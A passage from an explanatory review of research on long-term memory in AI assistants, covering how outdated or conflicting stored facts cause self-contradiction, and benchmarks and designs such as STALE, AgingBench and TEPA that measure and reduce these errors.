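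A second experiment isolates the effect of the old statement. Each prompt contained four statements. One was the new statement, and the other three were either all unrelated or the old one and two unrelated ones. The prompt included the rule that higher numbers replace lower ones and did not offer the option to abstain. Without the old statement, Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6%. The accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a model's answer changed from right to wrong, the wrong answer was the old value.

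For 41 of the 74 questions, Qwen2.5 gave two incompatible answers at temperature 0, depending only on whether the old statement was in its context. An agent whose searches only sometimes return the old statement would contradict itself on those questions.

Allowing the model to abstain was not a good solution. With an earlier prompt that encouraged it to answer "UNKNOWN", Qwen2.5 gave the old value for 27 questions instead of 41, but it gave the correct answer for only 9 instead of 33. It also abstained on 34 questions when the context contained no conflict.

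The results probably overstate how often a model would choose the old launch budget. Many of the old values are true, and many of the new ones are absurd. For example, the statements change the capital of Australia from Canberra to Oderzo. Without any memory, the model got none of the 74 questions right, so its training also biased it towards the old values. Training wouldn't have taught it a user's budget. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names, or with the order of the statements reversed.

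### Which cues make a model trust the old value

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied how this choice depends on the size of the model and the appearance of the old note. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on everyday tasks such as booking a room. In some tests, memory was the only source of the answer. In others, the prompt also contained a current record, such as a calendar entry with the right room. Each cell shows how often the model acted on the old value:

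| What the model receives | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new values in memory, no current record | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Old value in memory, and a current record | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the old note made to look as current as possible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The two larger models almost always chose the right value when the old note looked old, but they did worse than the small models when it looked new.

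Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the old note in every combination to find out which cues mattered. Giving it a newer date than the current record made the two larger models follow it 52 and 56 percentage points more often, but the smaller ones only 26 and 15 points. A difference of one day was enough, and a larger one added little. Removing the label that identified the text as a note changed the rate by 23 to 39 points, while attributing the note to an official source changed it by only 11 to 14. Putting the old note first misled the smallest model and slightly helped the two largest, but this reversal didn't appear in a comparison with Llama models.

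The larger models could read the dates correctly, which presumably made them easier to mislead with a wrong date. Preferring the newer of two notes is sensible, but memory software can give old information a new date, for instance when it stores the assistant's mistaken answer or rewrites a note. A designer can reduce this risk by storing the date the user stated a fact separately from the date the software wrote the entry.

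The models also followed outdated information when it was presented as a document instead of a memory. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiment, the smallest model followed the same wrong item 62% of the time when it was a document and 31% when it was a memory, while the largest showed no reliable difference between the two. The experiment used fixed prompts and small models, so it shows how a model handles conflicting text, but not how often a complete memory system produces such conflicts.

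### When nobody announces the change

In each of the 400 scenarios in *STALE*, a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without mentioning it. In half of the cases, the remark and the memory concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the change follows indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg but never says what this means for the commute.

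The researchers placed each pair of remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked about it in three ways. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds. A second question presupposes the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A third mentions neither remark but has a good answer only if the model applies the change, such as a request for this week's commute plan. The table shows accuracy when both remarks concerned the same attribute, and the overall score for both kinds of scenario:

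| System | Direct question | Question presupposes the old fact | Task that depends on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 1.0% | 22.0% | 8.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing systems. Indirect changes were harder, and its accuracy on them was 69%, 14% and 55% for the three kinds of question. Four of the five existing memory frameworks scored below 10% overall. They all used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model that scored 8.7% without any framework, so their low scores reflect the model as much as the memory software.

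On the direct questions, LightMem, the best of the five systems, retrieved the new remark in 77.5% of cases, but the old one ranked first in 88.2%. Even when the new remark was among the results, LightMem failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those that presupposed the old fact. Earlier, when the new remark entered the store, LightMem had found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

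### Why the answers to a presupposing question conflict

Because every scenario included all three questions, the percentages also give a minimum rate of inconsistency for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that presupposed the old fact. In at least 62% of the scenarios, it therefore identified the fact as outdated but complied with a request that treated it as current. For Qwen3.5 27B, the minimum is 72%.

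In the launch budget example, the user might ask on Monday, "Is the budget still 40,000 euros?" and the assistant might reply that it is now 55,000. On Tuesday the user asks, "Which venues fit our 40,000-euro budget?" and the assistant lists venues that "fit your budget of 40,000 euros". This is a self-contradiction because the two replies give incompatible budgets for the same launch at the same time, and the assistant doesn't acknowledge any change.

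Although the user introduced the old figure on Tuesday, the assistant still contradicted itself by going along with it. If the user had meant the figure as news, for instance because the company had cut the budget again, the assistant could have accepted it, but it would have had to say that it was changing its answer. Otherwise, the user has two conflicting statements and can't tell which one the assistant stands by.

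The objection is stronger when the assistant never repeats the premise. A reply that only lists cheap venues doesn't state a budget. By the definition used here, that is a mismatch between words and actions, and the 62% probably includes many such replies. *STALE* also put each question to the model separately, so the model couldn't see its earlier answer. A deployed agent might have stored Monday's correction, which could help it reject the premise on Tuesday.

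### Longer histories contain more outdated entries

The number of superseded facts grows with every month of use. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten users over a week, a month and a quarter, averaging 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions per user. Each quarter-long history contained about 1,170 changes to what an agent should remember, and 37% of these were updates or deletions.

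A usual memory score counts how much valid information an answer contains. Uddin and colleagues subtract a penalty for outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts that the judges check. If an answer includes three of four required facts and one of two outdated ones, P is 0.75, A is 0.5 and λ is 2/6, so the score is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58.

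For six memory systems that all used GPT-4o mini, the average penalty rose from 18.2 points with a week of history to 29.5 with a quarter, out of 300 across three kinds of task. Their scores before the penalty fell as the history grew, so the penalty rose from about 12% of that score to 29%. For language models that received the history directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points. This was not an improvement, because the longer histories no longer fit into the context and the models lost old and new facts alike.

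A-Mem's penalty rose from 9.1 to 37.9 points, while Mem0's rose only from 10.4 to 12.3. Mem0's ability to delete contradicted entries may have helped, but Mem0 also included the fewest current facts over the quarter, so it may have remembered less of everything.

Outdated entries mattered most when the agent gave advice. The researchers examined 25 wrong recommendations by hand and attributed 16 to outdated memories. In one of these, the user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. In tasks that required recalling or combining facts, missing memories were the main cause of errors. The conversations are simulated, and the penalty counts outdated content, not contradictions between two answers. AgingBench, covered in the next section, measures losses after revisions in running agents.

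### Conflicts that agents fail to notice

An agent that notices two conflicting values can ask the user which one is right, or at least mention both. This becomes harder when several agents share the work. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, two documents might give different figures for a company's revenue. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 then had to report any problems they found, either working alone or as a lead agent that had to leave the reading to worker agents.

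| | One agent | Lead agent with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents retrieved both conflicting figures | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the agent that led the review | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 13.2% |

The workers found more of the conflicting pairs, but left most of them out when they summarised their findings for the lead agent. A worker that has read only one of the two figures has no reason to think it is disputed, and may leave it out. When a single worker read both figures, the reports flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for one agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, the reports flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for one agent.

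Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception and flagged slightly more conflicts with workers (17.8%) than alone (15.8%). The best overall result was 24.2%, when the lead agent could read documents itself and choose whether to delegate.

These conflicts were between documents within one task, not between old and new memories. But an assistant that sends one worker to search its notes and another to search past chats could lose the second budget figure in the same way. Even the single agent flagged less than a third as many conflicts as it retrieved, which fits the results for two values in one context.

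### Marking or removing the old value

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which value is current. In one of Hu and Ramachandran's tests, the four models were right 37% to 49% of the time when given only an old and a new item. Adding each item's source and date raised accuracy to 79% and 72% for the two smaller models and to 90% and 95% for the larger ones. Removing the old item raised accuracy to 95–100% for all four. A conversationally worded instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

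A system can keep an old value out of the context without deleting it from the store. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives each entry a key for its subject, such as "launch budget", and a value, such as 40,000. Each entry is either active or revoked, and a search returns only active entries. Revoked entries stay in an archive, much as the graph variant of Mem0 keeps outdated relations.

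The software counts the observations that support an entry, s, and those that conflict with it, f, and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software revokes an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be too slow for a well-established entry. After ten supporting observations, q is 11/12, and it would then take 25 conflicting observations to bring q below 0.3. The software therefore also revokes an entry when its success rate over recent tasks falls below 0.34.

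Zhou and colleagues tested this on a stream of 160 tasks, in which the agent had to choose the right tool. Partway through, the right choice changed without any announcement. During this full reversal, the success rates were:

| Memory | Success rate after the reversal |
|---|---|
| TEPA | 0.950 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Latest successful value overwrites the old one | 0.210 |

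The agent did worse with append-only memory than with no memory, because an outdated entry kept leading it to a tool that no longer worked. Overwriting also failed, but for a reason specific to this test. The software stored only successful attempts, and the outdated entry kept the agent from making one that would replace it.

The task is very artificial. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions, and the researchers supplied rules that assigned the right key to every observation. The phase with the reversal lasted 40 tasks, so a success rate of 0.950 means about two failures before the software revoked the old entry, after which success was automatic. A version with real files gave the same rate because it used the same schedule and update rules. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, the rate fell to 0.777.

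In a test closer to the launch budget example, a real language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered questions about numbered statements from the benchmark that Poikarayil and colleagues used. TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 0.890, and append-only memory scored 0.583. So when a user states the new value outright, as in session 12, overwriting works as well as revocation, whose main advantage is that it keeps the old value on record. TEPA did worse than append-only memory on questions that required combining several facts (0.040 compared with 0.080) and on a very long history (0.000 compared with 0.350).

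### Memories that depend on the old value

Revocation by key works only if the old and new entries have the same key. If the software files one figure under "launch budget" and the other under "event spending", both stay active. The broken leg example in *STALE* is harder, because an injury and a commute are different subjects and would have different keys even if the software assigned keys carefully.

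*STALE* introduces a prototype, CUPMEM, for such cases. When new information arrives, a language model identifies which other parts of the user's life this might affect, searches the entries on those subjects, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. It can also mark a subject as currently unknown, which prevents the agent from falling back on the old fact. With GPT-4o mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model without it. It rejected outdated premises in 78% of the scenarios with a direct change and 75% of those with an indirect one.

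However, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43% on tasks where the agent had to apply the change without a prompt, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. A weak model may therefore still fail to use an accurate store properly. The same team also built both the prototype and the benchmark, and nobody has yet shown that the prototype works as well on real conversations.

The project assistant would need this kind of search as soon as the budget changed. Suppose it advised in session 5 that a venue was too expensive for a launch with a budget of 40,000 euros. In session 12, the software updates the budget to 55,000 euros but leaves the venue advice unchanged, because that entry has a different key. In session 30, the assistant may then give the new budget and, in the same reply, reject the venue as too expensive, although the new budget would easily cover it.

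## Locating the cause: experiments that replace one part at a time

Suppose two project assistants each answer 45 of 100 questions about past sessions correctly. The first has complete notes, but its search often misses the relevant ones. The second has a good search, but its notes leave out much of what the user later asks about. A better search would help only the first. An experimenter can tell the two apart by replacing one part of the memory system with an oracle, an ideal version of that part, and measuring how much the answers improve.

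Con-RAG isolated a single cause in a similar way by keeping the documents fixed, and *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* did so by removing the old statement. AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, does this for complete memory systems over many sessions. The results below come from the revised version of their paper, except where the text mentions the first version.

### One wrong answer from six systems

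In one of the benchmark's simulated histories, the user says in session 6 that their budget app is PennyTrack and in session 7 that it works with ZephyrBank. In session 34 the user says that Alex has a finance tracker, CoinWatch, and in session 40 that CoinWatch works with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems, all running on GPT-6 Luna, which bank the user's budget app works with. Six answered StarlingBank, the bank that works with Alex's app, instead of ZephyrBank.

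The search was at fault in three of the six. The simplest of these stored every message unchanged. Its search found both statements about banks but missed the messages that named CoinWatch and its owner. The StarlingBank message began with "It integrates with", so it seemed to be about the user's own app. When an oracle supplied the missing messages from the store, GPT-6 Luna answered correctly.

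In the other three, the information was already lost or broken in the store. None of Mem0's 373 items connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack, and the summaries in the other two no longer mentioned ZephyrBank. All three systems gave the right answer only when the model read the original messages. The seventh system, a notebook that GPT-6 Luna maintained itself, had recorded both apps with their owners and answered correctly.

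A model can also receive everything it needs and still name the wrong bank, which is a failure in use. Reading the context doesn't always reveal which kind of failure occurred. The first system's context contained the word "ZephyrBank", so an engineer checking the logs might well have blamed the model instead of the search.

### How AgingBench builds its histories

The benchmark has six scenarios: a research assistant, a lifestyle assistant, a project knowledge base, a software planner, a personal notebook, and an assistant for travel, shopping and email. A program inserts facts into otherwise ordinary conversations and records when each fact appears or changes, so it can compute the correct answer to each question. In one history, the user gives their library membership number as 46912 in session 1 and later mentions the numbers of an uncle and a cousin.

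Some questions require a single fact, while others require the model to link several statements, give the current value of something that has changed, or count items. The main tests used histories of 50 sessions (about 122,000 tokens), with questions at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. Each combination of memory system and model ran on 18 histories, or 12 for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Further tests used 200 sessions.

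Zhu and colleagues tested six models and ten memory systems. Two of the systems search the original messages. Three keep a text that the model reads in full: a notebook it edits, a summary it rewrites after every session, and a "consolidating" memory that keeps the latest session word for word and merges older ones into a summary. The other five, including Mem0 and A-Mem, use a language model to turn the conversations into entries that the software searches.

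The model must answer with only a name or a number, which a fixed rule compares with the answer key, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. A later check found that the rule had wrongly rejected about 0.3% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.04%. An audit flagged 3.7% of the questions as flawed in some way. GPT-6 Sol answered 99.0% correctly when it read the full history, so almost all the questions are answerable.

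The software freezes the memory at each checkpoint, so the agent's answers are never saved to it, as they might be in a deployed assistant. The planted facts also come from the user. AgingBench therefore tests whether an agent keeps giving the same library number, but not whether it stays consistent with its own earlier advice on a supplier.

### The three conditions

The agent answers the same questions about the same histories under three conditions:

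| Condition | Who writes the memory | Who retrieves from it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as it is, accuracy A₁ | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Oracle retrieval, accuracy A₂ | Agent | Oracle | Agent |
| Oracle context, accuracy A₃ | Oracle | Oracle | Agent |

With oracle retrieval, the model receives the relevant entries from the agent's own store, whatever it searches for. If it now gets a question right, the store contained enough information and the agent's search had failed. With oracle context, it receives the relevant messages from the original history. Questions that only this condition fixes point to a loss in writing. If the model still gets a question wrong, the failure must be in use. This gives:

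retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

write error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

The three errors add up to 1 − A₁, the share of questions that the agent originally got wrong. Suppose the project assistant has accuracies of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Its retrieval error is 0.25, its write error 0.20 and its use error 0.10, for a total of 0.55. Improving the search could therefore raise accuracy the most, but even a perfect search would leave 30% of the answers wrong.

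Both oracles also return competing statements, such as the cousin's library number, without marking which is right, so the model still has to choose between them, as it would with a very good real search.

A notebook or summary that the model reads in full has no retrieval step, so the second condition doesn't apply. For these systems, the researchers check whether the correct value is in the text. They count a write error if it is missing and a read error if it is there but the model overlooked it.

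### Where the errors were

The paper's figures for GPT-6 Luna allow an approximate split of the errors on single facts after 50 sessions:

| Memory | Correct | Not retrieved or overlooked | Missing from the memory | Use error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over original messages | 62% | about 36% | 0% | 2% |
| Notebook edited by the model | 87% | about 1% | about 9% | 3% |
| Consolidating summary | 2% | about 0% | about 95% | 3% |

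The middle columns are calculated from the accuracy, the use error and the share of facts missing from memory. They are approximate because the use error may cover more types of question than the accuracy does. Even so, they show that the first system needs a better search, while the third has already lost nearly all the facts by the time it is asked a question.

The use errors are this low because the oracle gives the model clean evidence. Zhu and colleagues also added the same evidence to the text the model had received from its memory. The use error after 50 sessions rose from 0.02 to 0.20 for Mem0 and from 0.03 to 0.14 for the consolidating summary. It stayed at 0.02 for the search over original messages. Extracted and rewritten notes therefore seem to distract or mislead the model more than raw messages do.

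The first version of the benchmark produced different profiles. On the project's website, Zhu and colleagues report overall failure rates of roughly 0.60 to 0.82 across three models and three scenarios. Failures in use were the most common type in the research scenario, while failures in writing were the most common in the lifestyle scenario. In the notebook scenario, the most common type depended on the model. The revised version has new questions, models and scoring, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Designers should probably measure their own system's profile instead of relying on a published one.

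### Why this is a diagnosis and not an exact split

Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a diagnosis that points to a candidate stage, and don't claim an exact causal decomposition. One reason is that some questions need two repairs. In the example with accuracies of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, suppose that the wrong answers break down like this:

| What the question needs | Share of all questions |
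|---|---|
| Better retrieval only | 0.25 |
| Better writing only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 |
| Better use of the context | 0.10 |

Oracle retrieval fixes only the first group, so the questions that need both repairs count as write errors, which total 0.20. Replacing writing first would have raised accuracy from 0.45 to only 0.55, making the write error 0.10 and the retrieval error 0.35. The split therefore depends on the order of the replacements, even though the agent is the same.

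An oracle also changes more than the stage it replaces, because it removes irrelevant text from the context. This can fix an answer that went wrong because the model was distracted. The calculation then attributes that error to retrieval or writing, although a less distractible model might have avoided it. A supposedly better condition might occasionally lower accuracy, which would make one of the calculated errors negative. If the drop is more than random variation, the researchers report an anomaly and don't interpret the number as the size of an error.

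### Keeping everything or rewriting it

AgingBench also measures what kind of loss occurs. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory after 50 sessions. Interference is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in memory. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value. With GPT-6 Luna, the losses were:

| Memory | Compression | Interference | Revision |
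|---|---|---|---|
| Search over original messages | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| A-Mem | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Mem0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| SimpleMem | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Notebook edited by the model | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Consolidating summary | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The first and last rows show the trade-off most clearly. A store that keeps every message loses no facts, but the search often returns competing entries or old values. The consolidating summary rarely gives an old value but loses almost every fact the user stated only once. In the project assistant, the first design would tend to mix up the two launch budgets, while the second would keep the new budget but lose the advice on supplier B.

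Some features of the test may make the results for the consolidating summary more extreme than they would be elsewhere. The researchers limited the summary to about 2% of the length of the history, and a larger limit might have saved more facts. In the main test, each changing fact has 24 versions in 50 sessions, so the current value is usually only a session or two old, and this memory keeps the latest session word for word. Its interference figure is based on only about 4 of the 144 sampled facts, because the rest were no longer in memory at the end.

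Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no system is best on every measure, but SimpleMem and the notebook had low losses on all three with this model. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook's losses were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable for a capable model with room to write good notes.

Questions that depend on the whole history are harder to answer. In the tests with 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna read the full history and answered questions about an item that had held 30 successive values. It gave the current value correctly in 83% of cases and the previous value in 64%, but it counted the values correctly in only 6%. A separate counter that the software updates after every change would avoid these counting errors.

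### Confident answers from a failing memory

In AgingBench, agents often gave a wrong answer instead of reporting a gap in memory. With GPT-4o mini and a search over original messages, accuracy on single facts fell from 95% at session 8 to 58% at session 50. The model rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The correct facts never changed, so at least 37% of the questions went from a right answer to one that was not right. If few of those later answers were refusals, most were contradictions. The instructions required a bare name or number, which discourages refusals.

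One fact shows how this can develop over many sessions. In session 4, the user mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. Later sessions mention the favourite cosmetics brands of other people. GPT-4o mini, which maintained its own notebook, gave these answers when asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand:

| Checkpoint | Is VelvetEssence in the notebook? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
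| Session 8 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| Sessions 12, 16 and 20 | Yes | MoonAura |
| Sessions 25 and 30 | No | No information |
| Session 35 | No | SparkSilhouette |
| Sessions 40, 45 and 50 | No | LushLuxe |

The notebook had recorded VelvetEssence as a "store". When a note about a neighbour's enthusiasm for MoonAura was added, it was the only note that mentioned cosmetics, and the model used it. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The model first answered that it had no information, but then answered from later notes about other people's brands. Of the 45 pairs that these ten answers form, 22 are contradictory.

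GPT-6 Luna lost the same fact in a different way. It rewrote a summary after every session, and the line about VelvetEssence gradually moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Between sessions 31 and 35, the summary repeatedly exceeded its word limit, and the software cut off the end. After that, the model usually replied that it had no such information, but at session 45 it named another brand, PrismAura.

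Direct questions overstate how well memory works in practice. Zhu and colleagues also turned questions into tasks, such as asking the agent to draft an email to the user's nutritionist instead of asking who the nutritionist is. Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. The agents could complete the tasks when given the evidence, so the wording alone doesn't explain most of the fall. A task gives the search fewer clues about which fact to retrieve, and a model writing an email may fail to use a name in its notes.

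Most failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information. Some drafts left a placeholder or omitted the name, which isn't a contradiction. Others used someone else's value. If the project assistant gives the correct budget, 55,000 euros, when asked but writes 40,000 in an email to a venue, the two statements conflict, even though the assistant would have passed a memory quiz.

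### Replacing the model that writes the memory

Companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant while keeping the user's memories. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the memory after 30 sessions and let the new one do all later writing. The model that answered the questions stayed the same. A second run of the same history without the replacement served as a control. The table gives the difference between the two runs in the share of stored facts that survived to session 50, in percentage points:

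| Replacement at session 30 | Notebook | Rewritten summary | Consolidating summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini by GPT-6 Luna | +21 | +3 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Luna by GPT-4o mini | −18 | −24 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 by Haiku 5.5 | +1 | −22 | −64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 by Haiku 4.5 | 0 | +5 | +4 |

The upgrade from Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 did the most damage. When each model ran alone for 50 sessions, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts from the consolidating summary and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. After the upgrade, Haiku 5.5 took over notes that Haiku 4.5 had kept in good condition and updated them the same way it had updated its own. GPT-6 Luna shows almost no effect in the same column because its summary had lost 97% of the facts anyway.

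Results varied a lot between histories. The average loss for the rewritten summary was 24 points, with a standard deviation of 50 points over 18 histories, which gives a standard error of about 12 points. The 21-point gain and the 18-point loss for the notebook are more reliable. In the systems that search messages or extracted entries, the replacement changed the share of surviving facts by at most 3 points. Because a new model can't easily damage text it doesn't rewrite, keeping the original messages is a simple precaution before an upgrade.

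Other kinds of maintenance besides replacing the writer can also cause losses. The first version of the benchmark also tested deleting the conversation transcripts and leaving only the condensed memory. According to AgingBench's *Reference & methodology*, final recall in one such test was 0.083, compared with 0.250 in the control, and it didn't recover. In the three-stage calculation, this kind of damage looks like a write error, because the facts are missing from the store in either case. Identifying the maintenance event as the cause requires a comparison with an undisturbed run.

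### Different models reading the same memory

A new model may also interpret an intact memory differently from the old one. Given the note "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off", one model may assume that the client has agreed and another that the matter is still undecided. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested how often such differences arise and whether clearer notes reduce them.

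They generated 176 artificial memories, about half of them ambiguous, and gave each one to models from three families along with two questions or requests. A program extracted the claims in each response and checked whether the responses supported each other's claims. Agreement, scored from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.73 for the 172 memories with usable results.

Rewriting the memories to make conditions and dates explicit raised agreement by 0.009, well within the range of chance. Adding an explicit description of the user's emotions raised a separate score for emotional consistency by 0.050 compared with the original memories. None of the researchers' six comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the emotional consistency result had an uncorrected p-value of 0.010.

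A response can lose points for leaving out a claim as well as for contradicting one, so an agreement of 0.73 doesn't mean that the models contradicted each other 27% of the time. The score also doesn't show how much disagreement the change of model caused, because sampling makes answers from the same model differ too, and the experiment didn't measure by how much. If repeated answers from one model agreed at 0.75, replacing the model would have added almost no disagreement, whereas at 0.95 the replacement would account for most of it.

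Vadnere and Lonarkar offer two explanations for the small effect of clearer notes. The true effect may be too small for the experiment to detect, and detecting it would require about 10 to 15 times as many memories. Or the differences may come mainly from the models themselves, so that no rewriting of the notes would remove them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Its checks also relied on models from the same family as one of the models tested.

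A company could test an upgrade to the project assistant's model by giving the old and new models copies of the same memory store and asking each about supplier B several times. If the answers differ more between the models than within each model, the extra disagreement would be the effect of the upgrade.

### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Better models might make these failures disappear, and some of AgingBench's results support that hope. The table gives accuracy on single facts after 50 sessions:

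| Model | Full history in the context | Notebook edited by the model | Search over original messages | Consolidating summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 19% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32% | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 88% | 62% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 87% | 62% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 92% | 69% | 8% |

Newer models remove most of the errors when the model reads the full history or writes its own notebook. They help much less when an index decides which messages the model receives, because even a better model can't use a message it never receives. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model reduces errors only in the stages it performs.

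The consolidating summary complicates this rule because the model writes the summary itself, yet accuracy was 8% or less with all five models in the table. The tight word limit and repeated rewriting probably explain much of this. The model's ability also matters, but it doesn't always improve with a new version. Under the same limit, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 kept far more facts than Haiku 5.5. So a stronger model may repair a stage it performs, but only if the design gives it enough room and the model is good at that task.

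A designer can also have the model do more of the retrieval. In SimpleMem, the model plans its searches and reviews the results. SimpleMem lost 0.11 to interference with GPT-6 Luna and 0.04 with Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 0.37 and 0.29 for the search over original messages. SimpleMem also writes its entries differently, so its search method may not account for the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that retrieval can improve along with models if a model controls it.

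A model that controls its own memory may still fail to check it. The first version of AgingBench included coding agents that managed their own files. According to the benchmark's documentation, these files preserved about 85% of what the agents needed, whichever model they used. When asked, however, GPT-4o mini in the OpenHands software recalled only 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code recalled 74%. The software differed as well as the model, so the gap between the two can't be attributed to the model alone.

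The claim about stronger models is therefore most convincing for stable facts in a history short enough for the model to read in full. The AgingBench results can't show whether it holds for opinions, because every question in the benchmark has one correct answer. The advice on supplier B doesn't, and a stronger model that reads the delivery record, the earlier advice and ten later remarks may have good reasons to reach a new conclusion. Acknowledging the change is a separate skill, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

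### Generated histories and real use

Because a program generates the histories, the researchers know every correct answer and can vary one factor at a time, but the results can't show how often a real assistant fails. The main test puts as many competing statements into 50 sessions as the researchers otherwise spread over 200, and gives each fact 12 direct competitors, such as the library numbers of 12 other people. Few users mention that many similar facts. Real users also repeat what matters to them and correct mistakes, whereas many of the planted facts appear only once and nobody reacts to a wrong answer. Failure rates in ordinary use could therefore be much lower, though a project with many similar clients or budgets might come close to the test.

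Other simplifications could have the opposite effect. Most questions ask directly for a name or a number, and tasks proved harder. Because the agent's answers never enter the store, the benchmark can't show errors that grow when an agent reads its own mistakes. The 18 histories for each system also reuse base conversations, so they are less independent than they appear.

Measurements from deployed agents would settle some of this, but Zhu and colleagues leave that to future work, and the project's website asks for partners who can share production records. The first version's documentation already describes a tool for analysing such records. It finds requests that a user repeated and compares the first and last replies, as well as the tools the agent used each time. It also looks for cases where an agent switches from one value to another and back.

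Such a tool could show how often behaviour changes in real use, but not how many of the changes are contradictions, since some replies should change, as with the launch budget. If it compares replies by their embeddings, it may also treat "use supplier B" and "don't use supplier B" as almost identical. To find the contradictions, someone would still have to read each pair of replies and know what happened between the first reply and the second.
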